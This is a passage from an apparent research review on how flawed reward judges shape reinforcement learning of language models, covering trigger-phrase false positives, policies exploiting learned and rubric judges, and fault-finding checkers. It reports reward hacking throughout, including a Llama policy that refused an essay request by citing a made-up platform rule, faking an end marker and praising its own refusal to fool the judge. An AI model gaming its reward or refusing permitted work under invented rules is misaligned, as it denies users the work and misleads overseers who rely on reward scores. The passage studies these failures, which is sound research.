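The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. They normally appear in worked solutions, so they spread along with correct answers until the checker accepted nearly everything. The last two phrases have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but only the more frequent one caused a collapse. In that collapse, the policy ended up repeating the prompt, which contained the phrase, instead of answering it. The policy that could have exploited "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and learned arithmetic.

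Egashira and colleagues say that rare phrases of this kind fade because the oracle reward doesn't reinforce them, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the policy trains on the faulty checker, which accepts the phrase every time. Competition between rewarded behaviours is a more plausible explanation. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that when two answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other, at a rate proportional to the difference between their probabilities. The derivation assumes separate parameters for each prompt, but the same effect could let correct answers displace a rare trigger phrase before it becomes common.

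Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding in a formula that predicts the loss of accuracy from the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The four examples don't fit it. The final reward was 0.02 for a product of −0.017, 0.89 for −0.008, 0.72 for 0.011 and 0.68 for 0.033. The sign of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency both matter, but multiplying the advantage by the frequency doesn't distinguish a plateau from an escape.

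The test also covers a narrow range. A phrase in 5% of answers isn't rare, and each phrase had only one run of at most 300 steps, so the experiment can't show how rare a trigger must be before a developer can safely ignore it.

### A smaller error region that did more damage

The near-miss checker accepted wrong answers on either side of the true value. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues restricted it to accept near misses only above the true value or only below it. The restricted checker made fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, so it began with a lower FPR. Training still went worse, especially for OLMo.

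Suppose the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110. A policy whose answers scatter by a few units does best by aiming for the middle of the range, which is the right answer. Once the policy is close, this checker stops rewarding further improvement. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the middle is 105. A policy that aims at 100 then fails on about half of its near misses, so it gets more reward by systematically overestimating.

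Someone choosing between the two checkers by their error rates before training would have picked the more harmful one. The FPR doesn't measure whether accepting bad outputs moves the policy towards good outputs or away from them.

### Persistent false positives that did not spread

Real test suites also accept the same wrong programs every time, even when no one has added errors on purpose. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this harms training. The judge was a set of unit tests rather than a learned model, so it was easy to keep fixed and to replace with a stricter one.

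Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the MBPP Python problems. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from a project called MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the data. The original tests would count as acceptable if using them lowered the score on new problems by less than 1.5 percentage points.

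The policy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 new problems, scored with the larger test suites, it did only 0.20 points worse. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 worse, well inside the margin.

False positives, the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, also did not become clearly more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Training did have opportunities to reinforce them. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive, so only false positives received positive advantage.

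Some of these programs were correct, because the larger test set also has faults. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that 48% contained real bugs, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. In the most persistent case, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another, so the policy had not settled on a single trick. Zhang concludes that training with these tests selected for mistakes the model was already making and did not introduce new ones.

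Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave similar results, and their false positives did not grow in new runs of 800 steps either. The evidence for this is fairly strong for DeepSeek, but the Llama experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points over the full run.

The result may not generalize far, partly because the models learned little in either set of runs. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by less on the second benchmark. At 95% confidence, the data can't rule out a loss of up to 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of the average gain. The models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks were short, and the 800-step runs reused the same 250 problems. A larger model might find a shortcut that these models could not, and a longer task might offer more shortcuts.

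### Why the two experiments disagree

In the arithmetic experiments, one behaviour earned a reward on every problem, whereas with the leaky test suites, each wrong program usually earned a reward on only one problem. Li and colleagues isolate this difference in a model small enough that they can calculate the probability of every possible answer.

Their policy is a tiny transformer that answers 64 single-digit multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepts the right answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, which leaves the false positive rate unchanged. Before training, about 13% of the probability the policy gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones. When each question had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 questions shared one, the share averaged 16% after training,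 and true accuracy was 84%, compared with 97% when each question had its own.

The policy uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns on one affects the others. If the judge rewards a wrong answer on one question but rejects it on many others, the policy becomes less likely to give that answer on every question, whereas if the judge accepts it on most questions, the policy becomes more likely to give it on all of them. When the researchers gave each question its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

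The increase to 16% is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and five ended below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, all ten rose, by an average of 60 percentage points. So sharing reliably makes a false positive harder to remove, but whether it grows also depends on the size of the updates. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis for why larger studies disagree, but it fits both experiments, since "python" worked on every sum and a faulty program rarely works on a second task.

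In the same model, two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Removing errors that the policy repeats across prompts improves true accuracy far more than removing the same number of isolated errors.

### What makes a false positive exploitable

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that its rate determines how severe each outcome is. The experiments above support this, but the conclusion is partly circular. The survey calls a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, which largely implies that the policy will learn to exploit it. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can recognise these errors before training.

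The policy can learn to produce a false positive only if it can produce the feature that triggers it. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in its answers, so the error that destroyed the other models had no effect on it. Some features are easy to produce but hard to control. When Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The rate rose further when the range was wide or close to the length that the policy was already learning to write.

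A policy can also take time to find a feature that the judge wrongly rewards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases and tracked which ones policies found. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to find. A short training run can therefore make a judge look safer than it is.

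The judge must also reward the feature reliably. When the checker accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, performance no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends on the oracle reward, so the checker's acceptance rate can't change it for a given set of outputs. A better explanation is that the word earned less reward on average.

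A policy that solves 20% of problems earns an average reward of 0.2 from honest attempts. A wrong answer with a trigger earns an average of 1 if the checker always accepts it, 0.8 if the checker accepts it 80% of the time, and 0.5 if the checker accepts it half the time, so all three triggers earn more than honest attempts at first. Once the policy solves more than half of the problems, honest attempts earn more than the 50% trigger, and at 90% they also earn more than the 80% trigger. They never earn more than a trigger that the checker always accepts. A policy that rarely solves problems is therefore the most exposed, because it has the most to gain from a trigger and needs the longest to improve enough for honest attempts to earn more. With learned judges, the policy can end up giving almost the same empty output to every prompt and still earning full reward.

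An average error rate measured in advance can miss all of this. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which tries to predict exploitation before training, groups potential false positives into families. A judge's FPR on the specific output a policy tends to write can differ from the family's average by up to 67 points. GRPO reinforces the outputs the policy samples, so a useful audit has to measure both how often the policy writes a given bad output and how often the judge accepts it.

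## What happened when policies were trained on accepting judges?

Researchers chose the checker's errors in the trigger-word experiments, but a learned judge's errors are unknown in advance. To see their effect, researchers have to train a policy on the judge's verdicts and score that policy with a more trustworthy measure. Plesner and colleagues did this with the two language models that replaced the test runner in their Python experiments.

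### Two judges of Python programs

The smaller judge was Qwen3-4B and the larger one was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each judge's rewards were used to train one copy of Qwen3 8B on the MBPP problems. The scores below come from running the real tests on the validation problems. Before training, the policy scored 0.487.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Step of best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests (average of four runs) | 0.900 | 209 | 0.884 |
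| 30B judge (one run) | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| 4B judge (one run) | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |

Training with the 30B judge produced 93% of the improvement that training with executed tests did. Training with the 4B judge produced just over half, and the policy then lost about a quarter of that gain while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges had recall above 90%, so recall didn't distinguish the useful judge from the poor one. The 4B judge had lower precision, so false positives are the most likely cause.

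Plesner and colleagues caution against that conclusion for two reasons. They ran only one seed per judge, and chance can matter a lot when rewards are poor. In their runs with executed tests, the standard deviation of the best scores was 0.01, but it was 0.11 when they flipped half of all groups. The gap of 0.17 between the two judges is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Their archives also don't show which of two reward rules each judge run used for missing or badly formatted code, so the runs may have differed in more than the judge.

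The second warning is that each judge scored only its own policy's outputs, so the 4B judge's low precision could be a result of the failed training as well as a cause.

The decline is also hard to interpret because the judge scored training problems while the real tests scored validation problems, so overfitting to the training problems could produce the same pattern. Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the runs with executed tests used the same problems and declined much less after their peak. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge would be expected to peak early and then decline, but Plesner and colleagues did not identify any exploit.

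### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a larger comparison using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Eight frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards. Wang tested 12 policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs per pair.

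Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a calibrated score between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes". To count false positives, Wang also set an acceptance threshold for each pair, at the score that accepted 80% of correct answers before training (a recall of 0.80). The starting FPR ranged from 16% to 56%, which put J between about 0.24 and 0.64, high enough that every policy should have learned if the errors had been random.

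The table shows seven of the pairs. The last two columns compare the start of training with step 150.

| Judge | Policy | FPR at start | FPR in steps 101–150 | Held-out answers accepted | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
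| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 27% | 89% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 56% | 98% | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 43% | 99% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The false-positive rate rose in all 12 pairs, and the judges accepted more held-out answers in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded this. Held-out accuracy, averaged over runs, never rose more than 4 points above its starting value in any pair. In the worst case, the judge accepted almost every answer from a policy that solved 2% of the problems. The judges were frozen, so the rise in the false-positive rate came entirely from changes in the policies.

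Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to improve the policies. Wang tested this by repeating the recipe with correct rewards. The 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5B policy improved by only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is not evidence against them. However, its collapse under the worst judges does count against those judges, because its accuracy ended close to where it started when the rewards were correct.

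The accuracy of the training samples rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs. With the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers to held-out problems rose by 23 points in 50 training steps. With greedy decoding, where the policy always chooses the most probable next word fragment, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. So the policy had mostly learned to give its most likely answers more consistently, but hadn't clearly learned to solve more problems. Correct rewards had the same effect by step 50, so the early rise doesn't show that the policy is exploiting the judge or that the judge is teaching the task.

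### A fluent solution with one wrong sum

One accepted answer shows how ordinary these false positives were. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly found that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5 7B, the hardest judge to exploit in the study, accepted this solution with a score of 0.82.

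Wang used a language-model agent to classify 220 accepted answers that the automatic answer checker had marked wrong. In 127, the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 had misread a quantity. Five were correct but had been marked wrong because the checker read the wrong number. Accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than rejected ones, so the policies weren't getting wrong answers accepted by padding their solutions.

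A filter for suspicious words would therefore have caught little. A person who reads a few outputs can spot tricks like "python" or "Certainly", but these policies raised the false-positive rate with answers that look like honest attempts. The error types don't show what the policies changed to earn higher scores. For example, arithmetic slips were no more common under the weaker Qwen judges than under the 7B one.

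### Does the judge's quality determine how much the policy exploits it?

Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Unlike recall and FPR, AUC doesn't depend on an acceptance threshold.

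To measure how far the policy exploited the judge, Wang calculated

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the rate at the start. If h is 0, the rate hasn't changed, and if h is 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer. The average of h over steps 101 to 150 is called the plateau. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Policies exploited better judges less. Within each model family, they also exploited the larger judge less.

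A rival explanation is that exploitation depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this. In one, the judge's advantage was larger for the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge than for the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge. If the explanation were right, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long to exploit its judge, but it reached an h of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison was also evidence against the explanation.

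Twelve pairs are still too few to settle the question. The plateau correlated less strongly with the gap (−0.30) than with AUC, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of exploitation is distinguishable from zero. The pairs also share judges and policies, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from another model family and could solve about as many problems as the policy. The study therefore gives little evidence about judges clearly less capable than the models they train.

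### A weak and a strong judge of rubrics

Medical advice has no single final answer to check, so the judge often grades against a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then scored the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, though it is not perfect.

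Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both. The false-positive figures that Gupta and Joshi cite for the weak judge come from this comparison. Like the MATH-500 figures, they are shares of all verdicts, so the judge's FPR must have been higher than these figures.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified criteria that the judge now marked as met but had rejected at the previous check. They counted how many of these all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Under the weak medical judge, the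 share rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Chance may explain part of the rise in the wrong share. Answers vary from one check to the next, so some criteria gain credit without any real improvement. Once real improvement stops, these credits make up more of the total, and the wrong share rises even if the policy exploits the judge no more than before. Chance can't explain everything, though, because the weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained by the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained by the strong judge was still improving at the last check, when it scored 0.316.

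The wrongly awarded credits were mostly simple oversights. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These proportions barely changed during training and were almost the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. As in Wang's runs, the policy learned to trigger more of the errors the judge already made instead of relying on one conspicuous trick.

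Training with a strong judge did not guarantee better answers either. Gupta and Joshi report that judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of information, so even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly could give an answer full credit for a fact without penalizing the padding or mistakes around it.

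### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons in writing before scoring. Their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference judge scored the policies' answers.

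Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies trained on them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the reference judge's scores still fell, but later and from a higher peak. Judges that had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning appeared to solve the problem. Policies trained on them also earned close to the maximum from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising.

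When a prompt asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, Liu and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, on the grounds that platform rules forbade writing essays. It added a fake end-of-response marker, text praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up rule that banned exactly this request. All 100 of the policy's outputs that the researchers inspected used the same strategy.

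The reference judge gave these refusals high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against this trick. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, scoring 89.6% on creative writing against a Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline. The rising reference scores therefore reflected a weakness shared by several judges, and anyone relying on those scores alone would have wrongly concluded that the training had succeeded.

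GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong judge in the rubric study, where its wrong credits showed no upward trend. The two results are compatible because the setups differed. In the rubric study, it checked specific criteria one at a time. Here it gave each answer one overall score, and the policy trained for up to 1,200 steps on a smaller judge that imitated it. The reference scores began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. A judge's reliability with one prompt format in a shorter run is therefore weak evidence that it will be reliable in other settings.

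### Maths judges that review what the rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked answers with rules first and sent only the rejected ones to a learned judge. The rules rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected many correct ones, and these mistaken rejections got worse as the policies got stronger. The judge could recover some of the correct answers but risked adding false positives. Unlike Wang's judges, it was given the reference answer.

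This arrangement worked with an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained on the rules alone. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. This is the clearest case in which a more accepting reward helped, probably because it accepted many correct answers that the rules missed and the policy found no way to exploit the judge.

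Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same judge to make it more accurate. On answers the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. On problems from the dataset that supplied the training questions, precision hardly changed (0.70 before, 0.69 after) and recall rose from 0.50 to 0.58. These figures imply an FPR of about 2% to 4% for both versions on the answers they reviewed. By all these measures, the fine-tuned judge looked about as good as the original or better.

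The policy learned to exploit the judge, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the judge's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's oracle scores at around step 450. The best checkpoint reached 55.6%, almost no better than using the rules alone, and reporting only that checkpoint hides any later damage. Huang and colleagues easily fooled judges that write out their reasoning, using empty characters, garbled text and similar tricks. Judges that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a policy trained with one of them didn't show any sign of exploiting it.

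That seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, in which judges without reasoning failed first. But Huang and colleagues' judges only had to compare a final answer with a reference, and a judge that does this without written reasoning may have fewer ways to go wrong. Wang's judges also answered without written reasoning, but they had no reference, and policies exploited all of them. Whether a judge reasons in writing is therefore a poor guide to its robustness unless we also know what it has to check and what information it has.

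### How far does offline accuracy predict the result?

Offline accuracy is a judge's score on a fixed set of labelled outputs, usually collected before training. Large differences in it predict differences in training outcomes. The rubric judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria trained a better policy than the one that agreed on 83%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from the VerifyBench benchmark, where judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it. The negative correlation between AUC and exploitation in Wang's study is consistent with these results.

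The prediction fails among judges that all score well. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Reference scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's examples | 86.0 | fell |
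| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference's examples | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference's examples | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the judge with almost the lowest agreement kept the reference scores rising. The third and fourth judges had opposite results, although their agreement differed by only 0.1 points. Even the two apparent successes ended in outputs that a person would reject, so agreement did not predict usefulness to people in any row.

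Gupta and Joshi collect more cases. xVerify, a specialised maths judge, was far more accurate offline than a rule checker, but as a reward it improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than the rule checker did. A judge that worked through checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. In another study, a judge of individual reasoning steps withstood a direct search for adversarial inputs, but a policy then exploited it during training.

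Wang's data contain a milder example. For the 0.5B policy, the Qwen 3B, Llama 8B and OLMo 7B judges had nearly equal AUCs (0.844, 0.842 and 0.829), but their plateaus were 0.82, 0.67 and 0.85. Wang also searched for a better predictor than AUC and tested the best candidate on three judges not used in the search. The candidate ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly and AUC ordered all three correctly, but a random ordering would do as well as AUC one time in six.

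One reason a judge's offline accuracy fails to predict its performance in training is policy shift. Offline accuracy is measured before training, so it can't cover answers the policy learns to write later.

How a judge became more accurate probably matters too. In the comparisons where accuracy predicted success, the better judge was often a larger or more capable model. In several of the failures, the higher accuracy came from training a judge on labelled examples. Such training can teach a judge shortcuts that work on ordinary answers but fail on unusual ones, although no study here tests this explanation directly. Wang, citing Huang and colleagues, similarly limits the AUC result to judges without special training for the task.

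A judge's accuracy also depends on the task. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the better judge in the Python experiments, agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on only 62% of medical criteria, and nearly all its errors were false positives. The two studies may have used different releases of the model, but the difference in accuracy is large. An offline test on the intended task can rule out a judge this inaccurate before any training, but it can't reliably identify the better of two judges that both score near 90%.

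## What changes when the judge looks for faults instead of successes?

The judges in the training runs above decided whether to accept an output. Other judges look for faults, for example by listing the bugs in a program or marking the false claims in an essay. A positive verdict then means "fault found", so a false positive is a good output that the judge flags as faulty. Under the earlier usage this error is a false negative, and the name "false alarm" avoids the confusion.

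"High recall, modest precision" therefore means opposite things for a judge that looks for successes and one that looks for faults. In Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, engineers prompted a language model to decide whether a coding agent's patch solved its task. The model was too optimistic. It approved most good patches, which gave it high recall, but also many bad ones, which gave it poor precision. A fault-finder with high recall and modest precision is too suspicious, flagging most bad patches but also many good ones.

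### Converting one description into the other

Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a judge that looks for faults has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.60. It flags 380 of the faulty outputs. Those make up 60% of its flags, so it raises about 633 flags in total. The other 253 are false alarms, which means it flags 42% of the 600 good outputs.

If training rewards every output without a flag, the fault-finder becomes an accepting judge.

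| Measure | As a fault-finder | As an accepting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | 0.42 (good outputs flagged) | 0.05 (bad outputs accepted) |
| J | 0.53 | 0.53 |

For a share f of faulty outputs, fault recall R and fault precision P, the false-alarm rate is

a = R·f·(1 − P) / (P·(1 − f))

The accepting judge then has an FPR of 1 − R and a recall of 1 − a. J is R − a whether we describe the judge as detecting faults or accepting successes.

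It would be a serious mistake to read the original recall of 0.95 and precision of 0.60 as those of an accepting judge. On the same 1,000 outputs, an accepting judge with those figures accepts 570 of the 600 good outputs and 380 of the 400 bad ones. Because it accepts 95% of each, its J is zero and it provides no training signal.

A fault-finding judge's precision also falls as the policy improves. If only 10% of outputs are faulty and the judge's error rates stay the same, it flags 95 faulty outputs and 380 good ones, for a precision of 0.20.

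### What false alarms should do to training

If the false alarms are random, the earlier theory applies, and a J of 0.53 should slow learning without reversing it. A lenient judge with a recall of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.42 has the same J as the fault-finder but makes the opposite errors. The two can be compared using Rad and colleagues' formula for large groups, which gives the share of the clean signal that remains under each judge.

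| Share of good outputs | Fault-finder | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 52% |

The fault-finder does better while the policy mostly fails, and the lenient judge does better once it mostly succeeds.

In small groups, false alarms also make rewards sparser. If one output in ten is good, 57% of groups of eight contain a good output, but 38% contain a good output that this fault-finder accepts. The loss may be larger in practice, because false alarms can be most common when good outputs are rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that had no reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

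When false alarms depend on content, the policy can often avoid that content without harm, as Qwen did by answering sums in Chinese. But Gupta and Joshi note that false negatives covering a whole domain produced a plateau, presumably because the policy could not avoid them by rewording its answers.

Even random false alarms can discourage detail if the judge checks each claim and a single flag removes the reward for the whole answer. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of true claims and its errors are independent, an answer with 60 true claims has a 30% chance of receiving no flags, and one with 10 has an 82% chance. The policy can therefore increase its expected reward by making fewer claims.

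The faults that a fault-finder misses are ordinary false positives, so the policy may still learn to exploit them.

### Correct answers that a maths checker rejects

Like a judge that looks for faults, an answer-matching program rejects nearly every wrong answer but also some correct ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-examine 226,000 answers that a widely used rule checker had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake.

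As a fault-finder, the checker had a precision of about 0.62, close to the worked example. Its false-alarm rate could still have been much lower than 42%. The data included four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so if the checker was right to accept most of the responses it didn't reject, it rejected only about 10% of the correct ones. The paper's abstract describes the 38% as a share of all responses, when it is the share of rejected responses that were correct, and this makes the checker look far worse than it was.

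During training on 5,000 hard problems, on average 20% of the policy's outputs were correct answers that the checker rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, while the language models found none for 35%. So about 30% of the prompts for which the checker found no correct answer did have one, and GRPO learned nothing from them.

To repair these errors, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to review only the answers that the rules reject. Using this reviewer added 6% to the training cost. The table shows the final accuracy of policies trained with the rules alone and with both the rules and the reviewer.

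| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 → 54.5 | 57.2 → 60.0 |

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to match. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.2 points on average, though the same rule checker scored them and may have missed some improvement. The training problems were also ones on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so an ordinary dataset would probably show a smaller benefit.

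Removing hard-to-check problems from training seems to be a poor alternative. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on problems with easily matched answers, compared with 58.6% after training on hard-to-check problems with the faulty checker. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so answer format alone doesn't explain the gap.

The repair may introduce false positives, and Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how many. Neither policy shows the collapse that exploitation caused in other experiments.

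### A hallucination probe as the source of reward

A policy can also use a fault-finder's flags to identify what to repair. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct false claims in its own long answers. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and trained them on about five million claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked by searching the web.

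Detections become rewards in four steps:

1. The policy answers a question. One probe finds the factual claims, and another flags those with an estimated probability of at least 0.7 of being false.
2. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 responses in a separate context. Each response maintains, retracts or corrects the claim.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The best corrections earn 0.95 and the best retractions about 0.62, while maintaining the claim earns nothing.
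4. The algorithm compares the 32 rewards and updates the policy.

During training, all the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model, so the policy can't fool them by changing its own activations.

On the trained policy's answers, the detector had precision 0.88 and recall 0.61. These fell to 0.85 and 0.56 when the system inserted the repairs while the policy was writing the answer. The detector was cautious, unlike the suspicious one in the worked example. It wrongly flagged about 1.3 claims per answer, or roughly 3% of the claims that weren't false. Treated as a judge that accepts every claim it doesn't flag, it would have a recall of about 0.97 and an FPR of 0.39.

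A false alarm by the detector becomes a false positive in the reward, because the policy gets credit for withdrawing a true statement. When the detector flags a true claim, the right response is to maintain it, which earns zero. A correction that passes basic checks on form earns at least 0.1, and a retraction at least 0.065. The probes that score these responses were trained only on claims that Gemini had found false, so they had no examples of mistaken flags.

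The policy learned to do this. Before training, it kept 29% to 43% of wrongly flagged claims, depending on the random seed. It kept 3% to 9% after 60 steps and none after 360.

The policy may have lost little judgement. Before training, the model also maintained 39% of the false claims in the probes' training data, so its maintaining a claim was weak evidence that the claim was true. Altering every flagged claim is also reasonable when 88% of the flags are right.

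Prasad and colleagues count each true claim that the policy alters as a new error, so the harm can still be measured. With repairs inserted and the best of 32 responses selected each time, the policy fixed or properly retracted about 3.1 false claims per answer and damaged about 0.9 true ones. False alarms cancelled 29% of the direct benefit. Repairs succeeded on 58% of correctly flagged claims, so at that rate a detector with precision below about 0.63 would damage more claims than it repaired. The fault-finder in the worked example, with precision 0.60, would be just below that threshold.

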